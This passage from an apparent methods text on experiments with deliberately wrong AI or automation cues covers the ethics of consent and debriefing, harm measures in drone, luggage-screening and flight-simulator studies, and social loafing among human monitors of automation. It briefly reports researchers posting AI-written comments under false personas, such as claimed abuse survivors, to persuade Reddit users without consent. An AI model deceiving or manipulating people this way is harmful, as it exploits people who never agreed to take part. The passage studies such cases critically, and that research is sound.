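The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results. They argued that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that the researchers had psychologically manipulated users. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a copy of the forum's past discussions, without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands.

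The researchers apologized for breaking the rule but defended the study. They said that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that the subject was important enough to justify what they did.

Before the study began, the university's ethics commission advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university first told the moderators that it had formally warned the project's leader, but said that the risks were minimal and blocking publication would be disproportionate. After the public outcry, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also promised stricter reviews and said its researchers would consult online communities before future experiments.

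Yan and colleagues also hid AIs among people, but their participants had signed up for a study, were paid and could leave. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the AI teammates, explained the reason for the deception, and gave them contact details and sources of support. They report no complaints, which is mildly reassuring, though people who disliked a ten-minute chat may not have bothered to write. The Reddit users had not agreed to take part in a study. Besides hiding the AI, the false identities could influence the argument, because a claim to have survived abuse can serve as evidence.

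The researchers could have obtained consent by recruiting forum members who agreed to receive some AI-written replies over several months without knowing which ones. These volunteers would have been more watchful than ordinary users and perhaps more interested in AI, so the result would have been harder to generalize.

### Harm from wrong advice

The harm in a planned-error study is usually small, but some of it comes from the wrong advice itself. Professionals may find that they missed something they would expect a trainee to see. A score as low as some in the mammography experiment could hurt someone's confidence, or their career if an employer saw it. The experimenter should keep names separate from answers, refuse to share individual results with managers, and let participants decide whether to see their own. Participants who choose to see their results should also see the group's average,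 so that they don't mistake a common error for a personal failing.

False beliefs can also outlast the session. After Vicente and Matute disconnected the AI in their 2026 experiment, the students who had no information about its accuracy still misclassified 19% of the kind of image it had got wrong, compared with 3% of the mirror-image mixture, which it had always labelled correctly. Yet these students had noticed the AI's mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at 22.3%, when the true figure was 16.7%.

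Such people already know that the AI was sometimes wrong, so announcing it at the end would tell them nothing new. A useful debriefing shows them which kind of item the AI got wrong, explains the right rule and lets them practise on a few examples. The draft revision of the US psychologists' code has researchers correct misconceptions that participants "express", but people who have absorbed an error without realizing it won't express it, so the experimenter should correct it for everyone.

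Vicente and Matute invented the disease, the samples and the AI, partly for ethical reasons, since a student who learns a wrong rule about an imaginary syndrome can't harm a patient with it. The risk of harm is greater when the material is real, like the physics and probability questions that Jones and colleagues used.

A study can also leave people distrusting good tools, which is the harm Lu and colleagues meant their attacks on a bird classifier to cause. A radiologist who learns that a convincing product was fake might doubt a sound one at work, while another might decide that real products are safe because only the fake one failed. The debriefing should explain how the planned error rate compares with that of tools in use, if that is known, and make clear that the session did not test those tools. Researchers could send a short questionnaire a month later to check whether participants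 had become more or less willing to use them.

### A consent paragraph for the luggage study

This paragraph suits a study in which teams of three work at separate desks and a computer counts their votes:

> You and two other people will inspect 60 X-ray images of luggage. In some teams, software will mark the images. It can miss forbidden items and mark harmless ones, and it may make these mistakes more or less often than airport software. We will record your right and wrong answers. Until the session ends, we will not tell you everything about the study's purpose or the software, and we may mislead you about either. Please take part only if you accept this. Some people feel embarrassed when they learn about their mistakes. We will not show your individual answers to your teammates, teachers or employer. You can stop at any time and keep your full payment. Right after the session, we will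 explain what we held back, and you will have 14 days to withdraw your answers privately.

The consent form says that the researchers may mislead participants because the US exemption requires participants to agree to this in advance. The form must also cover matters such as the length of the session and whom to contact. The warning will make some participants more suspicious, but every team reads the same words, so the groups remain comparable. Jones and colleagues gave a similar warning and their consistently wrong AI still persuaded many people, so the warning needn't ruin the experiment.

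### Debriefing a team without exposing anyone

After answering the questions about what they suspected, each member should read the explanation on their own screen:

> The software in this study was a simulation. We wrote its output in advance and made it wrong on 12 of the 60 images, but right on the first ten so that you would have reason to trust it. We wanted to find out how often teams catch such errors, which we could not have done if you had known about them. We chose errors that can mislead careful people. The next page shows all 12 images and the right answers. This session did not test real airport software, so it isn't a basis for judging that software. You can use the code on your card to see your answers or, within 14 days, to withdraw them. Nobody else on your team can see your answers. You don't have to give a reason for withdrawing them, and we will not tell your teammates.

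Teams that worked without the software need a version of the debriefing that explains what happened in the other groups. Everyone else should see the same 12 images, even people who got them all right, because participants could glance at a neighbor's screen and see a personal list of mistakes.

The debriefing should not show how the team voted on each bag. On bag 31, Ruth answered "clear" and the team's answer was "search". With three voters, she could work out that Omar and Piet had both chosen "search". If she also learned that one person had changed their answer after seeing the frame, she would know it was Omar or Piet. Averages across all teams don't reveal this. Any private conversation should be the same length for every member, because if only Omar stays behind, the others will guess why.

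Members of a live team can't have this privacy, since everyone read Omar's message when he changed his mind. The consent form should warn people that teammates will see what they write. In the debriefing, the experimenter can tell the whole group that the software was built to mislead all of them, without replaying the chat or discussing particular bags. Each member can then ask questions privately. If one of the teammates was an AI, the experimenter should identify it, so that nobody leaves believing that a real person lied or was hostile to them.

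Withdrawal is harder to handle in a team study than in a study of individuals. If Omar withdraws from the luggage study, the experimenter can keep Ruth's and Piet's answers, because neither of them saw his, but has to discard the team's score. If each person has a 3% chance of withdrawing, a study with 40 three-person teams will lose about three or four team scores. In a live team, Omar's messages may also have influenced what the others wrote, so the consent form should explain what happens to a shared transcript. The people who withdraw may be the ones the software fooled most often, which would make the remaining teams look more vigilant than they were. The experimenter should report how many people withdrew from each group.

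## Measuring the damage: drone operators and a misleading target marker

After the last session, the experimenter must work out from the teams' answers how much harm the wrong cues did.

The drone study by Baker and colleagues is good practice because readers can check its published numbers against one another. Some of its results hold up well, but its most striking claim does not.

### Four ways to measure harm

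The simplest measure is accuracy on trials with a right cue, a wrong cue and no cue. Suppose luggage screeners judge 85% of bags correctly without software, 92% when the software is right and 55% when it is wrong. A right cue then adds 7 points and a wrong one costs 30. If w is the share of cues that are wrong, the overall effect is:

Effect = (1 − w) × benefit − w × harm

The software raises accuracy by 3.3 points when 10% of cues are wrong and lowers it by 0.4 points when 20% are wrong. The break-even error rate is 7/37, or about 19%. Because the experimenter chooses w, the share of wrong cues, studies should report the benefit of correct cues and the harm of wrong ones separately. Readers can then estimate the net effect using the error rate of their own software. This estimate is approximate, because people may trust software less when it fails more often.

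A second measure counts changes from right to wrong answers, so screeners must first give an independent answer. If the cue is wrong on 100 decisions, and screeners start with the right answer on 85 of them but abandon it on 32 of those 85, the rate is 32/85, or 38%. People also change their minds when they look again without a cue, so the experimenter should subtract the rate at which unaided screeners abandon right answers on a second look.

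The third is the link between confidence and accuracy. If Omar rates his confidence at 80 out of 100 when he is right and 60 when he is wrong, his ratings help his teammates judge when to trust him. They lose that help if a red frame makes him just as confident when he is wrong. The experimenter has to calculate this link separately for wrong-cue trials, because the many trials on which people are both right and confident would otherwise hide the problem.

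Finally, the experimenter can compare the team's accuracy with that of its average member and its best member. The best member is hard to identify because the top scorer on a few trials is partly lucky. If eight equally skilled people each have an even chance of judging each of 12 wrong-cue bags correctly, the highest scorer will get about 70% of them right on average. Picking the best member using one set of trials and scoring that person on another is safer.

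### What the drone operators did

In the study by Baker and colleagues, each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and watched the view from a drone flying over a landscape. When an object came into view, a coloured marker appeared over it. Red meant that the AI had classified the object as a target, and blue meant a non-target. After two seconds the marker turned white as a warning, and half a second later it disappeared. Participants had these 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

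The experiment had six blocks of 50 objects, 20 of them targets. In half the blocks, the researchers cut the light by 50% and lowered the sun to imitate night, a condition they call high workload. They recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17, excluding three because of poor recordings or technical faults. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong.

Nobody worked in a team. The researchers afterwards combined the recorded answers into every possible group of two, four, six and eight.

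The study lacks two of the four measures. It could not measure accuracy without a cue, because every object had a marker, or count changes of mind, because participants answered only once.

### From two votes to eight

The two-person votes were right on 91.72% of trials with a right marker, 46.53% of trials with a wrong one, and 84.53% of all trials. A two-person vote is right exactly as often as its average member, so these figures also measure individual accuracy. If the two people agree, the vote is their shared answer, and if they disagree, a coin toss makes it right half the time.

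The three percentages also reveal how often the AI was wrong:

w = (91.72 − 84.53) / (91.72 − 46.53) = 0.16

So about 16% of the markers were wrong, or roughly 24 of the 150 objects in the dark blocks.

If voters' errors are independent, the accuracy of a larger team follows from the accuracy of one person. With random tie-breaking, a team of eight does exactly as well as a team of seven, so the chance of a right decision is the chance that at least four of seven people are right:

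P = 35p⁴q³ + 21p⁵q² + 7p⁶q + p⁷

Here p is the chance that one person is right, and q is 1 − p. The table applies this method to each team size. The researchers did not report the table's figures, which are calculated from the two-person results.

| Team size | Right marker | Wrong marker | All trials, allowing for the marker | All trials, if every error were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 46.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
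| 4 | 98.1% | 44.8% | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 43.5% | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 42.4% | 90.7% | 98.6% |

The last column is calculated without regard to the marker, as if each operator were right 84.53% of the time independently of the others. Eight such operators would reach 98.6% accuracy. Baker and colleagues report 89.35%, so the real teams lost more than 9 percentage points to correlated error.

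Most of that loss came from wrong markers lowering every operator's accuracy on the same object. The fourth column includes this shared effect but otherwise treats operators' errors as independent. Including it lowers the prediction to 90.7%, which accounts for about 8 of the 9 points. Objects that were hard for everybody could explain the rest.

On wrong-cue trials, the formula predicts 42.4% accuracy for eight people, and the reported figure is 42.65%. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because each of the 24 objects is worth about 4 percentage points. Still, it suggests that the operators didn't all fail on the same few impossible objects. On a typical wrong-cue trial, each operator had slightly worse than even odds of being right, and voting lowered the group's accuracy further.

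### Why voting made things worse

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority vote is more likely to be right as the group grows. If they are each right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and the best group size is one.

If three voters are each right 46.53% of the time, all three are right 10.1% of the time and exactly two are right 34.7% of the time. The majority is therefore right 44.8% of the time, slightly less often than a single voter. Each extra pair of voters makes a wrong majority slightly more likely.

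If the team kept growing, its vote would eventually follow the marker almost every time, whether the marker was right or wrong. A team of thousands would reproduce the AI's answers and have the AI's accuracy of 84%, which is lower than the 89.35% the eight-person teams achieved. On these assumptions, an organisation that kept adding reviewers could eventually lose the benefit of human review.

All this depends on the average operator scoring below 50% on wrong-cue trials. At 55%, voting would help, and eight people would reach about 61%. The difference between 46.53% and 55% is only about two objects in 24.

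Baker and colleagues also report that the average individual scored 43.5% on wrong-cue trials, which is inconsistent with their voting results. If votes break ties at random, the average individual should score the same as the two-person vote, 46.53%. If individuals did score 43.5%, a vote of eight independent people would score about 36%, well below the reported 42.65%. The individual average may have counted missed responses as errors while the vote scores excluded them. A miss rate of about 6.5% would turn 46.53% into 43.5%. Whatever the cause, this discrepancy makes it risky to read much into a gap of a few points.

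The best individual in each eight-person team averaged 82.6% on wrong-cue trials. Luck can't easily explain this, because if every operator had the same 46.53% chance of being right, the top scorer of eight on 24 objects would have averaged about 61%. Some people evidently resisted the marker much better than others, and majority voting lost that advantage. But a team can benefit from its best member only if it knows beforehand who that is, and Baker and colleagues describe the 82.6% as a theoretical maximum.

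### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence weighting should help if people who resist a wrong cue are surer of themselves than people who follow it. On bag 31, suppose Ruth rates her "clear" at 90, while Omar and Piet rate "search" at 45 and 40. A simple majority sends the bag for a search, but the weighted vote is 90 to 85 for "clear". The method fails if the cue makes people much surer of their mistakes. For example, if the red frame raises Omar's confidence to 60, the weighted vote goes to "search" by 100 to 90.

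When the cue was wrong, eight-person teams of drone operators were right 54.4% of the time if their answers were weighted by confidence, compared with 42.65% under a simple majority. Baker and colleagues warn that confidence ratings can become "systematically corrupted" when an AI misleads people. The ratings were clearly a poor guide, but they must have contained some useful information, because weighting by them improved accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points.

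*Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, suggests how useful confidence is when people make their own mistakes. It reports a similar drone task with 23 people and describes no AI marker. When sixteen-person teams split evenly on trials set in the dark, weighting votes by confidence picked the right side 99.4% of the time. That figure covers only tied votes, so it isn't directly comparable with 54.4%. But it fits the idea that people often know when they had a bad view of an object, and are less likely to know when a marker has misled them.

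Baker and colleagues put every rating on one common scale, so an operator who usually answers 95 has nearly twice the influence of one who usually answers 50. Comparing each rating with that operator's own usual rating would remove this advantage.

### A classifier that reads brain signals

The researchers wanted to test a safeguard that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They hoped an operator's brain might register what was really there, or a conflict between the object and the marker, even when the operator pressed the wrong button.

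The idea grew out of work at the University of Essex. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, used brain signals and response times to weight the votes of ten people making difficult judgements about briefly shown images. Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, extended the method to searching for objects in realistic scenes. Across three experiments, it beat both a simple majority and weighting by stated confidence. The computer in these systems makes no decisions and only weights people's own answers, as *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* explains. Weighting therefore cannot correct the team's decision when everyone gives the same wrong answer.

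The drone study went further and let the computer's predictions replace the operators' votes. The researchers built a separate classifier for each participant in four steps:

1. They took the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after it. For each of 32 electrodes, they calculated the signal's average, maximum and variability, plus its strength in three frequency bands. That gives 192 numbers per trial.
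2. They kept the five numbers that were most informative about whether the participant had answered correctly.
3. They trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for a boundary between two groups of examples, to separate right answers from wrong ones. Because right answers were far more common, they discarded some of them at random to make the groups equal.
4. They used the classifier's prediction as the participant's vote, and the trial's distance from the boundary as the weight of that vote.

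To turn a prediction that Omar is wrong into a vote about the bag, the computer also needs to know what he chose. The natural method is to keep his answer when the classifier predicts he is right and reverse it when the classifier predicts he is wrong. If the researchers did this, the "neuro-decoupled" team still depended on the operators' button presses. The AI could also still influence the signal, because the red or blue marker was on the screen for most of the recording.

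On trials with a wrong marker, the eight-person classifier team scored 68.3%, about 26 points above the majority vote and 14 points below the best individual. Random guessing would also have beaten the majority vote on these trials, with 50%, so a score on them alone doesn't show that a safeguard is worth having. Only 16% of markers were wrong, so the 26-point gain adds only about 4 points to overall accuracy. A 5-point drop on trials with a right marker would cancel that gain. The reported votes imply that the majority vote scored about 98% on those trials, so the classifier team would have to score above roughly 93% on them to do better overall.

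### From 98% to 68.3%

The first version of the paper, posted in November 2025, gave the classifier team's accuracy as 98%. The current version, from December, gives 68.3% in its abstract and acknowledges that the team didn't beat the best individual. But its discussion section still contains the 98% figure and the claim that the team outperformed its best member. Anyone citing the study should use the lower figure and specify the version.

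Even 68.3% may be too high, because the researchers appear to have scored each classifier partly on trials they had used to train it. They describe training it on a balanced selection of a person's trials and then applying it to "all of their valid" trials. A classifier can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising their quirks.

The balancing step makes this worse. The usual procedure discards examples only from the larger group, the correct answers, so the training set keeps every wrong answer, and those are the trials on which the safeguard has to work. An operator with average accuracy in the dark gave about 23 wrong answers. If the researchers trained a separate classifier for the dark blocks, it would have had about 46 examples for choosing five of 192 features. With so few examples, some features will separate right answers from wrong ones well by chance.

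The normal precaution is cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest, then rotating until every part has been the test. The researchers did use it to choose the classifier's settings, but by their description they had already picked the five features, so the test portions had influenced which features were used. Even without this mistake, the most common form of cross-validation is unreliable when the training and test samples come from the same stretch of recording, because neighbouring samples resemble each other, according to *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023). Schroeder and colleagues (2025), who include Stephen Fairclough, an author of the drone study, observe in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* that researchers often describe their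 choice of scheme in too little detail.

The 23-person experiment used a much stricter test. Baker and colleagues trained the classifier on 22 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each person. They also ended each recording 0.1 seconds before the button press so that the classifier couldn't pick up the movement. In the dark, its accuracy was 61.4%, and it recognised 64.8% of the correct answers and 46.3% of the wrong ones.

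That is only slightly better than guessing. Uninformed operators were right 77.55% of the time, so a program that always predicted "correct" would have scored about 78%. Reversing every answer the classifier marked as wrong would have lowered the operators' accuracy to about 61%, because it would have made many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

Baker and colleagues instead used the signal to settle tied votes. They report that it chose the right side 57.2% of the time for teams of two and 88.2% for teams of sixteen. The first figure is about what the classifier's hit rates predict. For teams of sixteen, the same rough calculation gives only about 67%, assuming that each prediction counts equally and that errors in people's brain signals are independent. The strength of each prediction may add some information, but the gap needs an explanation before anyone relies on the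 larger figure. In daylight, the same method made tied teams much worse, with accuracy falling towards 10% for teams of eight.

The original idea could still be right. An operator who can't see a difficult object clearly may have no detectable trace of the right answer, but one who sees it clearly and follows a wrong marker might. Testing this would require using the stricter method on people who had received wrong markers.

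### No objects without a marker

The drone study has no unaided baseline, but the 23-person experiment provides a rough one. If its 77.55% accuracy in the dark is a fair baseline, a correct marker raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points and an incorrect one lowered it by about 31. With 16% of markers wrong, the AI would have raised the average operator's accuracy by 7 points.

The same AI could have harmed teams. If eight people judged independently and were each right 77.55% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 89.35% for the teams with the marker. A cue can therefore make each team member more accurate on average but the team less accurate, because it leads members to make the same mistakes instead of different ones.

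That comparison probably overstates the unaided team's accuracy, because some objects are hard for everyone. In the 23-person experiment, majority votes by sixteen people were 94% to 99% accurate, depending on the light. If people's errors had been independent, the votes would have been 99% accurate even in the dark. The people and perhaps the objects also differed between the experiments. The result therefore doesn't measure the harm, though it is a good reason to run the comparison properly.

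All 17 participants in the drone study saw the same objects in the same order, so the wrong markers fell on the same objects for everyone, and those objects may have been harder to identify. Targets, for example, seem to be harder than non-targets. People in the 23-person experiment correctly identified 81% of targets and 90% of non-targets. A 9-point difference can't explain a drop from 91.72% to 46.53%, so the wrong markers very probably caused most of the drop. But a difference of that size could easily explain why the average fell below 50% rather than just above it.

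Counterbalancing the markers, as in the study of radiology residents, would have solved this. Putting a neutral white marker on some objects would also have provided the missing baseline.

### Seventeen people, 11.7 million decisions

There are 24,310 ways to choose eight people from 17. Applying each combination to about 300 objects, and adding the smaller teams, gives more than 11.7 million simulated decisions. This is a sound way to find the average result for these 17 people, but the teams overlap heavily. Two eight-person teams share nearly four members on average, and each participant belongs to almost half of the eight-person teams.

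The main result is uncertain. For the best of eight people to average 82.6% when the overall mean is 46.53%, individual scores must vary widely, with a standard deviation of perhaps 25 points. By a rough estimate, the average for operators in general could then plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 59%, because the sample was only 17 people. Voting would make a team much worse at the low end of that range and better at the high end. The study gives strong evidence that wrong markers mislead people, but weak evidence that they would push a new group's average below 50%.

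To express the uncertainty better, the researcher can draw 17 people at random from the original 17, allowing repeats, then rebuild all the teams and recalculate the result. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the result depends on who took part. The researcher should also resample the objects, because 24 wrong markers are a small sample too.

### When the marker arrives late

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast AI with a slow one. The fast AI's marker coloured each object at once and was right 78% of the time. The slow AI's marker took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. All the trials were supposed to take place in the dark.

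| Result on wrong-cue trials | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Eight-person team, votes weighted by speed of response | 74.15% | 100.0% |
| Eight independent, equal votes (calculated) | 50% | 73% |

The researchers conclude that fast cues cause "blind compliance" and that slow ones give people time to form their own view. But the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so operators may have treated them differently because one made more than twice as many mistakes.

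The team results are also much better than the individual error rate would predict. If about 39% of answers are wrong, some eight-person teams should contain several people who are wrong at once, yet every team apparently reached the right decision every time. Weighting fast responses more heavily could improve team decisions if fast answers were much more reliable, but in the 23-person experiment that method did badly on tied votes because the correct answers there tended to be slower. Alternatively, many operators may have run out of time while waiting for the slow marker, and these misses may have counted as individual errors but not as wrong votes.

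It's also unclear whether this is a separate sample. The number of participants and the average and spread of their ages match the first study exactly, and the procedure still describes alternating light and dark blocks. Until the researchers clarify this, the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Baker and colleagues say they used only brain-signal predictions for trials held out of training, which is an improvement. Adding those predictions raised the eight-person team's accuracy from 74.15% to 81.77% with the fast AI, and the four-person team's from 85.85% to 92.79% with the slow one. But the program also searched for the phase of the session and the response-time limit that best separated each person's signals. If it used the same trials to choose these settings and to score the result, the reported gains are still too large.

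The slow marker also makes harm harder to measure. In the 23-person experiment, the average response in the dark took 1.4 seconds, so some operators may have answered before a slow marker had changed colour, too early for a wrong marker to mislead them. The experimenter should record when each marker appeared and when each person answered, and leave the early answers out of the estimate of harm.

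## Testing whether a second person or a group discussion catches the error

The drone operators never met, so one who noticed that a marker was wrong could only cast a vote, whereas someone in a live team can tell the others. Organisations that put two people in a cockpit or control room rely on one to notice what the other misses and speak up.

The safeguard can fail in three ways: nobody notices the error, someone notices but says nothing, or someone objects and the others overrule them. On bag 31, the team wrongly sends the hairdryer for a search in all three cases, so the experimenter can't tell from the team's answer which one happened. The remedies differ because screeners who never look at the hairdryer again need a reason to recheck it, but if Ruth notices the error and stays silent, she needs a reason to speak up.

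### What to compare a team with

An experimenter should compare live teams with individuals and with groups of the same size whose members work separately. Suppose a lone screener recognizes a wrong frame 45% of the time. If three such people work separately and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 42.5% of the time, but at least one will be right 83% of the time.

Suppose live teams of three reach the right answer on 60% of these bags. Discussion has helped, because the teams beat the lone screener by 15 points and the majority vote by more. But if the members' own judgements were as good as those of the people working apart, the teams also got about 23% of the bags wrong when at least one member could have corrected the error. Comparing the teams only with lone screeners would miss that loss. It would also overstate the teams' advantage, because they use three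 times as much labour.

A team could catch nearly all of those errors by stopping whenever anyone objects, but it would then reject more correct advice. If each screener wrongly doubts a correct frame 8% of the time, at least one of three will doubt it 22% of the time. The experimenter therefore has to score teams on correct cues as well as wrong ones.

### Crews in the flight simulator

Skitka tested this in a second experiment with the flight simulation and its fallible monitoring aid. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 formed two-person crews. One member of each crew, the pilot, tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

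On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

Two independent checkers would have done much better. Someone who follows 3.25 of six wrong instructions is fooled 54% of the time. If either member could stop an error, it would get through only when both were fooled, which would happen 29% of the time, or on about 1.8 of the six instructions. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size. The journal version, Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), describes crews and individuals as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. That is slightly too strong, because an experiment with 48 crews and 48 individuals could easily have missed an improvement of half an error in six.

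Skitka also varied the instructions. Some participants were told they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others were told they had to. A third group was also told to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those only told they had to check and 3.84 for those who had the usual training. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this had no detectable effect. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

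The crews' results don't show where the second check failed, because Skitka counted button presses and only the pilot pressed buttons. A co-pilot who was busy with a multiplication problem may never have seen the gauge, or may have seen it and assumed that the pilot had too. The study also had no comparison pairs of students who did the same jobs without being able to talk.

A parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001, tested professional pilots. Two-person crews made the same kinds of error, but the experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison. Training and experience don't guarantee that pilots will check what an automated system tells them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced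 an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then reported in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The participants may have looked at the other indicators and discounted them, or they may not have looked. To try to find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated accuracies for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more accurate.

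Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check. The evidence is indirect, since a conflict between two instruments is much easier to notice when reading about it than when tracking a target with a joystick. If the conclusion is right, a second person can catch the error just by looking at the gauge and saying what it shows. The safeguard then depends on whether having a partner makes people check the gauge less often.

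### Two people checking the same machine

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Loafing is easy to confuse with trust in the machine, because both lead people to check less. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) separated the two by changing only whether people believed they had a partner. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action, while also doing mental arithmetic and changing the coolant in two tanks. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and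 pressure, within a few seconds.

Half the participants believed they alone were responsible for the monitoring. The rest met a partner, sat beside them with a partition in between, and learned that both would check the same system. The researchers told them that only the team's performance counted, and that a trial would count as checked for both if either one caught an error. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens.

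| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 (78%) |
| Each member of a pair | 84.6 (59%) |
| Pair, if at least one member checked | 125.0 (87%) |
| Two independent people who each check as often as someone working alone (calculated) | 137.0 (95%) |

Everyone had the same automation, instructions about its accuracy and other tasks, so trust in the machine can explain why people working alone skipped about 32 checks, but not why those with a partner skipped 28 more. The gap also grew during the session, as people with partners checked slightly less often and people working alone slightly more often, so a ten-minute experiment might have missed much of it.

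The pairs' advantage of 13 checks over individuals was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. That is possible, but about nine pairs are too few to establish it. By a rough calculation, the results are also consistent with a real advantage of 30 checks or more.

The experiment gives the clearest evidence of the first kind of failure. On about 19 of the 144 trials, neither partner had looked at both readings, so neither could have caught an error. The experiment can't show how many errors the pairs would have missed, because the automation never made one. The other two kinds of failure couldn't occur because the partners weren't allowed to talk.

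Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did include automation failures. Across two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs then did better than one person.

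A 25% drop doesn't always make the second person useless. If someone working alone catches a failure with probability d, each partner catches it with probability 0.75d, and a pair of independent partners catches it with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.75d)²

A loafing pair and a lone monitor catch the same share of failures when d is 8/9, or about 89%. If a lone monitor catches half the failures, the pair will catch 61%, but if a lone monitor catches 95%, the pair will catch only 92%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel out the benefit of a second person when errors are easy to catch. With hard errors, a second person can still help, unless a misleading cue leads both people to make the same mistake.

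The result with individual feedback also supports the loafing explanation. Both paired groups used the same machine and differed only in whether people expected to learn their individual results. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier Berlin experiment with 46 people, used the same three groups. People with a partner checked less and missed more unexpected failures, and the prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect.

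This creates a problem for experimenters, who usually need individual records. The luggage study's consent form tells participants that the researchers will record their right and wrong answers, which may make them check more carefully than they would at work. If real screeners would get no individual feedback, the form should say that participants' scores will be used only for research.

### When a robot has already inspected the part

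The work can also seem to have been done by a machine rather than another person. In Skitka's first flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today attributes this partly to social loafing, with the computer regarded as a team member.

In 2023, Cymek and two colleagues tested the idea with an industrial robot called Panda. As Reynolds describes in an article for the British Psychological Society, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards, four at a time. Some worked alone, while others received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects it found already marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. According to their paper, *Lean Back or Lean In?*, students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared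 with 4.2 for students working alone.

Both groups searched nearly all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The researchers suggest that those working with the robot looked less attentively. If so, a record of where people clicked or how long they spent would not have revealed the problem. In the chemical-plant experiment, too, opening a reading didn't prove that someone had understood it.

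The robot experiment can't separate loafing from trust as well as the chemical-plant one did. A student who has seen the robot mark many defects correctly has good reason to think few remain, and may search less intently without feeling less responsible. An experimenter could separate the two by giving everyone the same marked boards and information about the robot's accuracy, but telling only half of them that they would be held individually responsible for the final inspection. If that half found more of the defects the robot missed, trust in the robot could not explain the difference.

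Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* mentions other limits of the experiment. The students saw the robot's work but did not work directly with it, and they knew researchers were observing them. Linda Onnasch, the study's senior author, expects motivation to drop more on longer, routine shifts with little monitoring and feedback, but this experiment did not test that.

### Groups that discuss the AI's answer

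A second monitor who can't talk provides only part of the safeguard, because the team can't discuss the AI's advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI's predictions to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups did overturn a wrong prediction, they were more confident in their decision than individuals who did the same.

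Discussion made groups rely more on the AI without making them better at choosing when to rely on it. One possible reason is that talking often strengthens the view most members already hold. If most members lean towards a wrong prediction, discussion could make the error more likely, as majority voting did with the drone operators' wrong markers. The same process would also lead groups to accept more correct predictions. Testing this explanation would require knowing what each member thought before the discussion.

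Discussion looks better in a more recent experiment with live groups. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team also had two AI systems, chosen from 16 built by entrants in an earlier competition. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first discussed each question and gave a joint answer without AI help. They then saw both AIs' answers, confidence ratings and explanations, discussed the question again and gave a final answer.

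For one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly said nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the players kept their answer.

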